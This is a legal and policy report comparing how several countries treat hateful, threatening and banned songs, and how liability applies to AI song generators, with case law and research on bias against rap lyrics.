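The ban concerns public use. A person who listens to a banned song in his flat commits no offence unless the neighbours can hear it, according to *Das sieht verboten aus*, a leaflet for sports clubs by Aktion Zivilcourage. Somebody who generates the tune in a private account and leaves it there probably commits no offence either. That changes if he means to publish it, because section 86a also covers producing or storing such content in order to spread it. He must also have some idea of what he is using. A Munich court held in December 2025 that it is enough if a speaker accepts the possibility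 that his slogan belonged to the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary wing (LG München II, *Verwendung der Parole "Alles für Deutschland" als Kennzeichen einer ehemaligen nationalsozialistischen Organisation*, 2025). A teenager who hums a tune he learned from his great-grandfather, with no idea of its history, has not committed the crime, but the notes a filter analyses are the same whether or not he knows that history.

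Two rules protect artists. Section 86 exempts uses that serve art, research, teaching, reporting on history and similar purposes, and section 86a adopts the exemption. Courts also don't punish uses that obviously oppose the banned organisation, such as a crossed-out swastika. Prosecutors dropped a case over gold garden gnomes giving the Nazi salute because the artist was clearly ridiculing the Nazis. However, an artist's critical intent is no defence if the work doesn't show it, and one court described such a use as a swastika for catching the eye. A film composer who quotes the Horst Wessel tune in a scene set in 1933 should be safe. A user who sets it to a dance beat as a joke probably isn't, since Trips-Hebert says that the ban in principle covers even a single joking use.

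Germany's constitution also protects art directly. In 2000 the Constitutional Court overturned the conviction of a man who had played the punk band Slime's song "Deutschland muss sterben" ("Germany must die") at a demonstration. The lower courts had treated the song as a criminal insult to the state. The Constitutional Court said they had read the lyrics too literally and ignored a tradition of political verse that goes back to the nineteenth-century poet Heinrich Heine.

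### France: two rappers who pleaded fiction

French law also punishes hateful songs, mainly through the press law of 1881. The government confirmed to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that this law covers songs, and rap in particular, like any other public expression. The offences include insulting people because of their race, religion or sex, and provoking hatred, discrimination or violence against them. Prosecutors normally have three months to begin a case under this law, but longer for hate offences.

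Feminist groups complained about songs the rapper Orelsan performed in Paris in 2009, in which male characters rage at women and fantasise about hurting them. In May 2013 a Paris court convicted him of insulting women and of provoking violence against them, and fined him 1,000 euros, according to Atlantico's *Orelsan : condamnation du rappeur à 1 000 euros d'amende* (2013). An appeal court then found that the case had been brought too late. France's highest court reversed that decision in 2015 and sent the case to the appeal court in Versailles, which acquitted him in February 2016.

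The Versailles judges held that creative work enjoys a wider freedom, and that the songs gave voice to characters whose views a listener should not attribute to Orelsan. The most troubling detail is a lyric that alludes to Marie Trintignant, a real actress whose partner beat her to death. The lawyer Tricoire (2016) questions whom the lyric could have incited anyone against, even if the allusion made the violence more inciting, since the woman the character threatens is fictional. Tricoire welcomes the acquittal as a gain for creative freedom, but doubts that the affair helped the fight against violence towards women. *Du web au prétoire* (Hammou, 2020) notes that parliament wrote the freedom of creation into law five months after the acquittal.

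Nick Conrad also argued that his work was fiction. In 2018 the little-known rapper released a song whose title abbreviates a call to hang white people, with lyrics about killing white babies. The video shows him and another man torturing a white man. Conrad said he had reversed the roles in the history of slavery and lynching so that white viewers would feel its horror. In March 2019 a Paris criminal court convicted him of provoking crimes against life and gave him a suspended fine of 5,000 euros. Anyone relying on this trial court judgment should first check what happened on appeal, since Orelsan's 2013 conviction was later overturned.

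A lyrics check could use one difference between the two songs, which is that Orelsan's character abuses an invented ex-girlfriend in a story, while Conrad's lyrics give instructions about a group of real people. Conrad's explanation of the role reversal is plausible, but a listener has to already know it or find it in the video.

### The United Kingdom

The Public Order Act 1986, which covers England and Wales, treats race and religion differently. Words about race are a crime if they are threatening, abusive or insulting and the speaker either intends to stir up racial hatred or is likely to do so. One section deals specifically with distributing or playing recordings. For religion, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred. The Act expressly leaves people free to ridicule, insult and abuse religions. Either offence carries a maximum sentence of seven years,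 and prosecution requires the Attorney General's consent.

Under these rules, a song that calls people of one nationality vermin could be a crime, while the same song about Muslims or Catholics might not be, because it abuses a religious group without threatening it. Jews and Sikhs get the stronger protection because the courts treat them as ethnic groups as well as religious ones. A company would do better to protect all faiths equally, because a filter with a separate rule for each would be hard to defend.

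The stirring-up offences cover online calls for violence. On 29 July 2024, the day before that summer's riots began, Lucy Connolly called on X for mass deportation of migrants and said people could set fire to their hotels for all she cared. She pleaded guilty to intending to stir up racial hatred and was sentenced to 31 months in prison. The Court of Appeal refused to shorten the sentence in May 2025. The hymn about the hostel is more direct than her post, though her case did not involve a song.

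The best-known British conviction for hateful songs was under the Communications Act 2003, which makes it a crime to send a "grossly offensive" message over a public network. Alison Chabloz wrote and performed songs that mock Holocaust survivors and present the gas chambers as a hoax, and posted them online. A London magistrates' court convicted her in May 2018, and she received a suspended prison sentence. She argued that the songs were satire and that the court was punishing her opinions. A crown court dismissed her appeal in February 2019, and the High Court upheld the conviction later that year, after argument about whether posting a video counts as sending a message.

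The offence covers messages that are grossly offensive by the standards of an open, multiracial society, so the prosecution did not have to show that Chabloz had stirred up hatred in anyone. That makes it much broader and less predictable than the stirring-up offences. It would be a bad model for a content rule, because plenty of good satire is grossly offensive to somebody.

On threats, the Online Safety Act 2023 is close to American law. A person commits an offence by sending a threat of death or serious harm if they intend someone to fear that it will be carried out, or are reckless about whether someone will.

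British courts can also ban particular performers from singing certain kinds of song. In 2019 the London drill duo Skengdo and AM received suspended prison sentences for performing a track, because an injunction forbade them to perform songs of that kind. Another rapper could have performed the same words lawfully, so checking the lyrics alone could not have revealed the breach.

### What the European Convention adds

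Germany, France and the United Kingdom are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to restrict expression only where necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights applied this rule to violent poetry in *Karataş v. Turkey* (1999). A Turkish court had imprisoned Hüseyin Karataş for separatist propaganda after he published poems that celebrated Kurdish revolt and called for sacrifice. The European Court found, by twelve votes to five, that Turkey had violated his freedom of expression.

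The judges conceded that some passages, taken literally, could look like calls to violence, but they protected the poems for two reasons. The poems were artistic, so the judges read the violence as an expression of deep distress more than as a plan. Poetry by a private person also reaches few readers, which limited the danger.

The first reason depends on a judge having time to read the whole book. The second applies to most songs on a generator's site, because hardly anybody listens to them, but it does little to help a hit like the Dutch song against asylum centres.

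The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg does not always protect art either. In 2015 it refused to hear a complaint from the French comedian Dieudonné, whom France had fined over a show in which he brought a Holocaust denier on stage to receive a mock prize. Dieudonné said he was joking, but the judges looked at the performance as a whole. They considered that it had turned from entertainment into a political rally, and that he was using the European Convention on Human Rights to attack the Convention's own values.

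### Rwanda and South Africa: old songs in new hands

Incitement to genocide is probably the gravest charge that any court has tried over popular songs. Simon Bikindi, one of Rwanda's best-known singers, wrote songs before the 1994 genocide that praised Hutu solidarity and portrayed the Tutsi as former oppressors. An extremist radio station played them constantly during the killing. The UN tribunal for Rwanda found that the songs had served as propaganda, but it did not convict him for them because prosecutors had not proved that he wrote them to incite attacks or that he controlled their use on the radio in 1994.

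In late June 1994, he drove along a road in western Rwanda with a loudspeaker, urging Hutus to kill Tutsis and asking whether they had done so yet. The tribunal convicted him for this in December 2008 and sentenced him to 15 years. Its appeals chamber upheld both the conviction and the sentence in 2010.

The tribunal accepted that a song can be used for genocide by people other than its author. Bikindi's songs told a slanted history of Rwanda, and much of their danger came from when and where the station played them. This is a problem for a filter that decides once, before publication, from the lyrics.

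South African courts have dealt for over a decade with cases about "Kill the Boer", a song with violent words that comes from the struggle against apartheid. "Boer" means farmer, and also a white Afrikaner. Julius Malema, now leader of the Economic Freedom Fighters party, has often sung it at rallies. AfriForum, a group that campaigns for Afrikaners, has brought civil cases against him under the country's equality law.

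AfriForum won its first case in 2011, when the Equality Court in Johannesburg ruled that the song was hate speech. The parties settled before the appeal was heard. AfriForum sued again over later performances and lost in 2022. The Supreme Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal in May 2024, finding that a reasonable, well-informed listener would understand the song as political theatre by a politician invoking an old struggle. In March 2025 the Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal, so the 2011 ruling no longer reflects the law.

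White farmers who feel threatened by the South African chant have an understandable complaint, and in 2011 a judge agreed with them. Later courts disagreed because of the chant's history and the setting in which it was sung. An AI-generated chant with the same message about another ethnic group would have neither, so a filter can allow the South African chant and still block the imitation.

### Russia: a vulgar hit disappears

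Regulators can also use the law to remove songs that are neither hateful nor dangerous. In October 2026 Russian streaming services blocked an AI-generated song by DJ Narodnii whose chorus calls a lover a scumbag and a pig. Listeners saw a notice that it was unavailable at the request of Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, according to Meduza's *Russia's media regulator blocks viral AI-generated song 'You're My Scumbag'* (2026). The federal youth agency had demanded restrictions in late September. Yandex Music also removed five remixes. Narodnii received no warning.

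He had first posted the song to mock AI music, but it became a hit. He said that by the same logic the services should block every song with swearing, and that the words make sense to anyone who follows the story in the video. On the facts Meduza gives, he has a good case, because the song is explicit but attacks no protected group, threatens no identifiable person and urges no crime.

A company may have to obey such an order to stay in Russia, and it can do so by withholding the song there. Applying the order in every country would let one regulator block vulgar love songs worldwide.

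### Four songs in four countries

The comparison below uses four invented songs, each published openly online by an adult. In the first, a singalong, the singer calls people of one ethnic origin vermin but doesn't urge listeners to do anything. In the second, the singer gives a classmate's full name and street and promises to come for her with a knife. In the third, the singer tells listeners to burn down a named refugee hostel tonight. The fourth is the Horst Wessel melody on solo piano, without lyrics or commentary. The United Kingdom column gives the law of England and Wales. A court could reach a different answer on any of these songs if the facts were unusual.

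| Song | United States | Germany | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist, no call to act | Lawful | Probably a crime under section 130, because comparing people to animals attacks their dignity | A crime if it is intended or likely to stir up racial hatred; possibly also "grossly offensive" | Probably a crime, as a racial insult or provocation to hatred; a clearly fictional speaker helps the defence |
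| Threat to a named person | A crime if the singer was at least reckless about how people would take it | A crime, as a threat against an individual | A crime if the singer meant her to fear it or was reckless about that | A crime; a recorded death threat counts even if made once |
| Call to attack tonight | A crime only if the singer means it to cause an attack and it is likely to do so | A crime under section 111, even if nobody responds | A crime, as encouraging arson, and often as stirring up racial hatred | A crime, as direct provocation, even if nobody responds |
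| Banned melody, no words | Lawful | A crime under section 86a, unless it serves art, teaching or a similar purpose or plainly opposes Nazism | Lawful in itself; playing it to intimidate people could be a crime | Probably lawful in itself; the ban on Nazi emblems concerns things people wear or display |

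## Who is legally responsible for a song made with AI

The song threatening a named classmate with a knife can be a crime in all four of those countries. If a man makes it with a song generator, publishes it on the generator's site and sends it to a streaming service, the classmate could try to hold the man, the company behind the generator or the streaming service responsible.

The man is the easiest person to hold responsible everywhere. He chose the victim, supplied her address and published the result, and using software does not excuse a threat. His best defence, that he never noticed the threat, is believable only if the system wrote the lyrics. The company might also sue him. In July 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued a user who had allegedly made child sexual abuse material with it in breach of the terms of service. This seems to be the first time an AI company has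 sued a user over its own system's output (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Other people are suing xAI, arguing that the developer is responsible.

For the generator's company, most of the argument is about who wrote the words.

### Section 230 and the question of who created the song

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a man threatened a classmate in a Facebook post, the classmate could sue him but generally not Meta. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Neither provision blocks a federal criminal prosecution.

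The streaming service is in a strong legal position because someone else supplied the song, but recommending the song is riskier than storing it. Most courts have protected recommendation algorithms, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a child, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) recounts.

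The generator's company has a harder case. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, so a song can have two providers. If the man asked for an angry song about the classmate and the system added the knife, the company did much more than store his words. The magazine Reason argues that a chatbot like ChatGPT is the speaker of what it produces. A company could reply that its model only rearranges words that other people wrote, but the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* repeats law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have met before and can still commit libel.

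The company's position is much better if the user wrote every word and the system only sang them, because the threat is then entirely the user's. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue more broadly that AI output depends on what the user puts in, and that the tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Their argument is convincing when the user supplies the lyrics, but much less so when the system generates a death threat from a request that did not contain one.

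Even when the user supplies the lyrics, the system adds a voice, a tune and perhaps sound effects. These additions rarely make lawful words unlawful. Gunfire, which played behind Jamal Knox's rap about two police officers, might be an exception. If a generator added gunshots that the user hadn't requested to a song about a real person, that person's lawyer could argue that the company had helped to make the threat.

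The nearest ruling concerns advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money in a share scam alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the text and made some of the images in the scammers' ads. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because, if the allegations were true, Meta had created the language itself, even though the scammers had inspired it. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggests one reading of *Bouck* in which new material from a model falls outside Section 230, while material that the model repeats verbatim from the user may not. On that reading, a company whose model sings a user's lyrics unchanged keeps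 a good defence, but it may lose that defence if it offers to improve the lyrics.

*Bouck* has limited weight. It was an early ruling on unproven allegations, and in June the judge dismissed the case for a reason specific to securities law.

### What American courts have said about AI output

No court appears to have decided whether a company is liable for a threatening or hateful song made with its song generator. Copyright aside, none of the rulings below concerns music.

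| Case | What the AI produced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Chatbot messages to a teenager who later killed himself | A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025; the parties then settled |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A false claim that a radio host had embezzled money | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | A false claim that an activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
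| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A false claim that a state was suing a solar company | Back in a state court since January 2026, with no known ruling on the merits |
| Bouck v. Meta | Text and images for fraudulent ads | Section 230 defence failed in March 2026; dismissed in June on other grounds |
| Starbuck v. Google | False accusations of sexual assault and other crimes | A judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026; continuing |

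In *Garcia*, a mother sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over her son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claim and cited the failed suits over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", Courthouse News reports. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, according to the Free Speech Center. The case settled, so no higher court will review her order.

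A company that makes a song generator would probably do better on this point than one that makes a chatbot, because courts already treat songs as protected expression and a user who writes lyrics is plainly expressing something. That would help the company defend a murder ballad or a vulgar protest song, but not a true threat like the song about the classmate.

OpenAI won *Walters* without using Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* describes this as a calculated choice, because OpenAI could win on ordinary defamation law without risking a bad precedent. The journalist who received the false claim had not believed it, and the radio host who sued could prove neither fault nor damage. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), had found no report of an appeal by mid-November.

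In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court distinguished *Walters* because the judge in that case had ruled after seeing evidence. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's AI accused him of rape, stalking and shooting a man, among other things. Google assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Judge Meghan Adams did not decide that question. Starbuck had sent two notices to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements he is suing over, and Adams decided that these could help show that the people responsible knew about the problem. She also accepted, for now, the chatbot's own statement that it had spread falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users, though that evidence may not hold up later and matters less than the notices.

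The classmate's first complaint therefore matters a good deal. Before it arrives, nobody at the company may know that she exists. If the system produces another threat against her the following week, the company can no longer claim that it didn't know about her. Automation isn't much of an excuse either. In *Bouck*, Meta said that software had reviewed the ads, and the judge called this response "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman's blog fairly criticises the judge for barely addressing what it means for a machine to know something, but a company would be unwise to count on other judges being more sympathetic.

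Some pending cases come closer to incitement. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies over Grok's sexualised images, and both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). A song company that advertises a filter as catching all hate speech could face the same accusation whatever happens to Section 230.

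Section 230 may also have become more expensive to rely on. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that it is a defence against liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues that this removes its main benefit, ending weak cases early. A small company might then settle or block more songs because it can't afford a long lawsuit, even one it would win.

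### The European Union: hosts, authors and watermarks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also protects hosts. A host is not liable for illegal content that a user provided and asked it to store, as long as it does not know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. A host keeps this protection if it voluntarily searches for illegal content, and governments may not order it to monitor everything.

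A host must let anyone report illegal content. A notice gives the host legal knowledge only if a careful reader could tell from it that the content is illegal, without a detailed legal analysis. The classmate's notice would easily meet this standard, with a link to the song and proof of her address. A complaint that a murder ballad is disgusting doesn't give the host that knowledge, so the host can leave the ballad up. If it removes a song, it must give the uploader reasons, and all but the smallest platforms must also handle appeals. A host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must tell the police.

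The public gallery on a song generator's site looks like hosting under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Generating a song fits the definition of hosting poorly, because the user provides a request and the company's model produces the recording. Under the DSA's preamble, the liability exemption for hosts does not cover information that the provider itself developed, and no EU court has yet ruled on how this applies to a song generator. The company's claim to the exemption is strongest for lyrics that the user wrote.

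A German ruling on AI search summaries suggests how courts might assign responsibility for AI-generated songs. The Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making false claims in its AI Overviews, which had linked two publishers to scams. Glyn Moody reports in Techdirt that the court held Google directly responsible because the summaries were Google's own content and drew connections that did not appear in the linked sources. Google is challenging the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). A verse that an AI system writes about a real woman from a one-line request is in much the same position as those summaries.

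A company that loses the host's protection is not automatically guilty of anything, and the classmate would still have to win a case under national law. An injunction against repeating the song would be much easier to get than a conviction, because a German prosecutor would need to find a person who acted with intent.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act imposes a separate duty on companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio: they must mark the output in a form that software can detect. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market from that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). It therefore now covers every song generator on the EU market, including open-source ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to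 another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026). Songs already in circulation before 2 August 2026 do not need a mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The marking duty applies whatever a song's content, so complying with it is no defence to a claim about the lyrics. Marking could still help the classmate. If the mark identifies the generator, a streaming service can tell the company that runs it which song to look for, and the company can check which account made the song.

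### The United Kingdom: sharing brings a generator under the rules

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services where users can encounter other users' content. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it and remove it quickly when they learn of it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

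Ofcom said in a November 2024 open letter that AI-generated text, audio, images and video count as user-generated content when users share them on such a service. A generator with a public gallery is therefore covered, and the classmate can report the song there. A tool that only returns a private recording to the person who asked for it seems to fall outside these duties. Because of this gap, Ofcom said in early 2026 that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all AI chatbots. Before relying on the gap, a company should check the current rules and whether "chatbot" includes song generators.

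The Act can lead services to remove lawful art. A service must treat content as illegal when it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that someone committed an offence with the necessary state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. This standard is far lower than the criminal standard of proof. Services must have regard to freedom of expression, but a cautious company could still remove a drill track that no jury would convict anyone for.

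### When the countries disagree

A company can handle the classmate's song the same way everywhere. The Horst Wessel melody is harder, because publishing a solo piano version is lawful in the United States but usually a crime in Germany. An American student might want it for a film set in Berlin in 1933.

The company could apply the strictest law worldwide and refuse the tune to everyone. This is cheap to run and avoids legal trouble in Germany, but it blocks the most lawful art. The student loses a tune that even German law would probably let her use, because a melody detector doesn't analyze the film. The rule still fails when a song reaches a country whose law the company overlooked. For example, a satire of a king may pass every American and European legal test but be a serious crime in Thailand.

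Blocking by location would let the student publish the film music in the United States and withhold it in Germany. Yahoo faced this choice in 2000, when a Paris court ordered it to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify roughly 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses. Yahoo appealed to American courts, but soon banned most such items from its auctions everywhere. Location data has improved since then, and this approach does the least damage to art worldwide. It still restricts German film students if the block ignores their exemption. It also doesn't stop people from downloading the recording and posting it on other services. TikTok's Dutch block on the song against asylum centres was incomplete even within TikTok.

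The third approach is to let users generate what they like in private and apply restrictions only at publication. Songwriters can try out an ugly persona, and the film student can finish her score without asking anyone. At publication, the company also has a title and a description to help it judge the song. But it still has to decide which country's law to apply. And its check never runs if a user downloads a private song and uploads it to a German platform, or if the man with the grudge sends the file straight to his classmate.

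A combination works better than any of these alone. The system should block threats against real, identifiable people and direct calls to attack them before it makes the recording, in every country, because waiting for publication is too late and the loss to art is small. The company can apply bans on melodies, and most other rules that differ by country, at publication and according to location. It will not always be able to limit removal by country, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2019, in a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering a host to remove content worldwide.

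## Telling provocative art from hate, threats and incitement

A filter that blocks threats and calls to violence before the recording exists has to recognise them almost entirely from the words, and the same words can mean different things. Suppose a song includes the line "I know where you sleep." In a murder ballad, the speaker is a fictional killer. In a comic song, he could be a doorbell-camera salesman who is boasting and doesn't realise he sounds creepy. A woman might sing the line to accuse her ex-husband, who left it on her voicemail. A man who went to prison for stalking might sing it about his past. But the line is a threat if a man sends it to his ex-wife in the week she moves house.

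Slurs are also hard to judge because members of the group they insult sometimes reclaim them, as the Slants did with their band name, while the same word from an outsider can be an attack. A song generator usually can't tell whether the user belongs to that group, and the synthetic voice that sings the word doesn't belong to any group.

### Cues in the song

The most useful cue is a target someone could find. A full name with a school, street or workplace means much more than a first name, which appears in thousands of songs. A story rarely needs that much detail, but a person trying to frighten someone does. Details of time and place add to the danger. Jamal Knox's persona did not protect him, partly because his rap mentioned when two real officers finished their shifts.

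A direct call to act can be hard to interpret because it may be figurative. In a club track, "burn the place down" means "dance", and protest songs often use fighting as a metaphor. A call to act becomes serious when it has a real target and urges something a listener could do right away.

If a song has a narrative frame, with characters, a sequence of events and perhaps a punishment at the end, the violence is probably part of the story. The rapper Orelsan was acquitted on roughly this reasoning. But anyone can add a narrative frame to a threat, and a song that opens like a fairy tale and then gives a classmate's address is still a threat.

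Whom a song addresses also matters. The "you" in a ballad is usually the sweetheart in the story, while in a threat it is the victim, and in incitement it is the people who might carry out the attack. The lyrics often show which is meant, but not always, because a singer can address a fictional "you" whom one real listener recognises as herself.

Listeners use genre conventions to judge how literally to take lyrics. Drill fans expect first-person boasts about shootings, much as folk fans expect songs about drowned lovers. Someone who doesn't know the convention may mistake a boast for a confession. In experiments, people made this mistake with lyrics presented as rap even when the words came from a folk song.

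### The same lyrics with a different label

In her 1996 study, *Bad Rap for Rap*, the psychologist Carrie Fried gave people a verse from "Bad Man's Blunder", a 1960 song by the Kingston Trio, a white folk group. In the verse, the narrator shoots a deputy and goes home to bed with his pistol under his head. Fried told some people that it was a rap song and others that it was country, and the response was "drastically different", according to Stetson University's *Rap as Evidence* (2022). She also found harsher reactions when she attributed the lyrics to a Black singer.

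In 1999 Fried published a second study using the same verse, with people recruited in malls, coffee houses and similar places in a mid-size city in the American south-west. They rated how offensive and threatening the song was, whether it needed regulating and whether it would incite violence, and every rating was worse when the song was labelled rap. Fried reports that age, having children, musical taste and buying habits all affected whether people showed this bias. However, she gave little information about the participants, and the public argued fiercely about rap in the 1990s, so the result might be specific to that city and period.

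Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016), in *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music*, repeated the experiment with people they recruited online from across the United States. Participants rated 14 statements on a nine-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with 5 as neutral. The statements covered whether the lyrics were offensive, whether the song needed regulation (such as a warning label or a ban) and whether the lyrics were literal, meaning they described the songwriter's own life.

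The second experiment replaced the Kingston Trio verse with a bar fight from "A Boy Named Sue", sung by Johnny Cash. The third used the Kingston Trio verse again, described the songwriter as Black or white, and added a group that was told nothing about the genre. The table gives the size of the rap label's effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

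| Experiment | People analysed | All 14 statements | Needs regulation | Literal | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "Bad Man's Blunder" | 126 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | Not significant |
| 2: "A Boy Named Sue" | 231 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | Not significant |
| 3: first song, songwriter's race given | 314 | 0.31 | 0.30 | Not significant | 0.36 |

These effects are modest. With a *d* of about 0.32, a randomly chosen reader of the "rap" version would be harsher than a randomly chosen reader of the "country" version about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. In the second experiment, the average overall reaction was 4.69 for rap and 4.20 for country, so both groups were slightly more lenient than neutral. In the first experiment, hardly anyone wanted to ban the song under either label.

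Even a small bias matters in a filter because it changes decisions near the threshold. If human reviewers are half a point harsher on rap, they will still judge obviously innocent and obviously criminal tracks correctly, but they will misjudge many borderline rap tracks.

In the third experiment, people who were given no genre label reacted almost exactly as people did to the "country" label, so the difference between genres comes from the rap label making reactions worse. The songwriter's race made no measurable difference, unlike in Fried's 1996 study. Dunbar and colleagues suggest that people who know the songwriter's race may avoid judgements about him that could look racist, which might also explain why the effect on literalness disappeared. The role of age is also uncertain, because only the older half of the group reacted to the label in the first experiment and the second did not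 clearly repeat this.

Roughly 80% or more of the participants in each experiment were white, and they read a few lines on a screen, without music or a trial. The results also can't show whether the stereotype is accurate. Someone could argue that rappers are more likely to sing about their own crimes, and Dunbar and colleagues know of no study that tests this.

People's judgements of lyrics affect how they see the songwriter and even the fans. Dunbar and Kubrin (2018), in *Imagining Violent Criminals*, labelled the same lyrics as country, heavy metal or rap, and readers thought worst of the songwriter when they believed he wrote rap. Putter, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Character judgements of rap music fans*, asked 300 people about an invented student who liked a rap song. Seeing the lyrics made them rate the student as more capable of murder. PsyPost reports that in a second experiment,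 with 504 adults, more than 80 per cent recognised the lyrics as rap whatever label the researchers gave them. Hiding the genre from a song company's reviewers would therefore do little to reduce this bias, because they would recognise the style from the words, and a classifier trained on their decisions could pick up the same bias.

### Rap lyrics in court

American prosecutors have used rap lyrics in more than 800 cases and other art forms in only four, according to a database that The Baltimore Banner attributes to Erik Nielson of the University of Richmond. A gap that large is very hard to explain just by rappers writing more often about local feuds that end up in court, though that could account for some of it.

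Lyrics used as evidence often have little to do with the crime. At Vonte Skinner's trial for attempted murder in New Jersey, the prosecutor introduced 13 pages of his rap lyrics, none of which mentioned the shooting. The jury convicted him, and he received 30 years. The appeal judges ruled that the lyrics should not have been admitted because it is difficult to infer a motive from fiction. New Jersey's highest court agreed in 2014, ruling that lyrics need a strong link to the details of the offence to be admitted.

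The case of Olutosin Oduwole, an Illinois student, is closer to what a song generator has to deal with. Police found a page in his abandoned car that mentioned a rampage like the Virginia Tech shooting, and they found guns and notebooks of violent lyrics in his flat. He said the page was a draft of a rap. A jury convicted him of attempting to make a terrorist threat, and he was serving a five-year sentence when an appeal court reversed the conviction in 2013. Nobody had received the supposed threat. A generator's records also contain many drafts like this that only the user has seen.

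Texas prosecutors used James Broadnax's rap lyrics to argue for his execution. He had written them at 19 in a notebook that also contained thoughts and job leads (Lauer, 2026). After a jury convicted him of a 2008 double murder, prosecutors presented 40 pages of the lyrics as evidence of "future dangerousness", which Texas juries must consider before imposing a death sentence (PEN America, 2026). The jurors asked twice to see the lyrics again (The Washington Times, 2026). On 27 April 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear his challenge to the use of his lyrics. Texas executed him three days later, and he maintained his innocence to the end (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

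Three states now limit the practice. California passed the first law in 2022, and it cites Dunbar and Kubrin's experiment, according to Dunbar's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). Louisiana followed in 2023. Maryland's governor signed a law on 12 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. By May, a similar New York bill had passed the state Senate and a federal bill was before Congress, according to the Recording Academy (2026). A Missouri bill had passed the state House. Reason Foundation's *Maryland's new law protecting artistic expression should be a model* calls the Maryland law the strongest of the three because California and Louisiana only added instructions to their existing rules of evidence.

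Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Protecting Artists' Creative Expression (PACE) Act* (2026), before admitting a defendant's creative work as evidence, a judge must find it more likely than not that the defendant meant the work literally, that it is closely linked in time and facts to the alleged offence, and that it bears on a disputed fact. Its value as evidence must also outweigh the prejudice it causes. A company's reviewers could usefully borrow the first two tests by asking whether the song reads as literal and whether anything ties it to real events.

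The Act may not cover some AI-generated songs, because it protects only work eligible for federal copyright, which requires a human author. A defendant who wrote his own lyrics and had a machine sing them should be covered, but one who typed a single sentence and received a finished song may not be. Prosecutors could therefore find it easier to use violent lyrics against a defendant if a machine wrote them than if he wrote them himself.

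### The police and the drill clip

In January 2022 an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted 21 seconds of "Secrets Not Safe" by the London drill rapper Chinx (OS). The Metropolitan Police emailed Meta, Instagram's owner, asking it to review every post containing the track. They warned of revenge between gangs but did not allege that the song was illegal.

Meta's rule against veiled threats required two signals. The first was something in the post, such as a reference to past violence, and Meta found an allusion to a 2017 shooting. The second was outside confirmation that the post could be threatening or lead to violence, for which Meta relied on the police. Meta removed the clip and 52 other posts of the track, including Chinx (OS)'s own, and automatic matching later removed another 112. The penalty on the rapper's account led Instagram to disable and then permanently delete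 it.

In *UK drill music* (2022), the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, ordered the clip restored. The Board agreed that the lyrics referred to a real shooting, but found insufficient evidence that a reference to a five-year-old event put anyone in danger now. It wanted further evidence, such as a complaint from the person supposedly threatened or earlier lyrics that had led to violence. No user had reported the clip. The Board also thought Meta should have considered that drill artists compete through violent boasts, many of which may be untrue.

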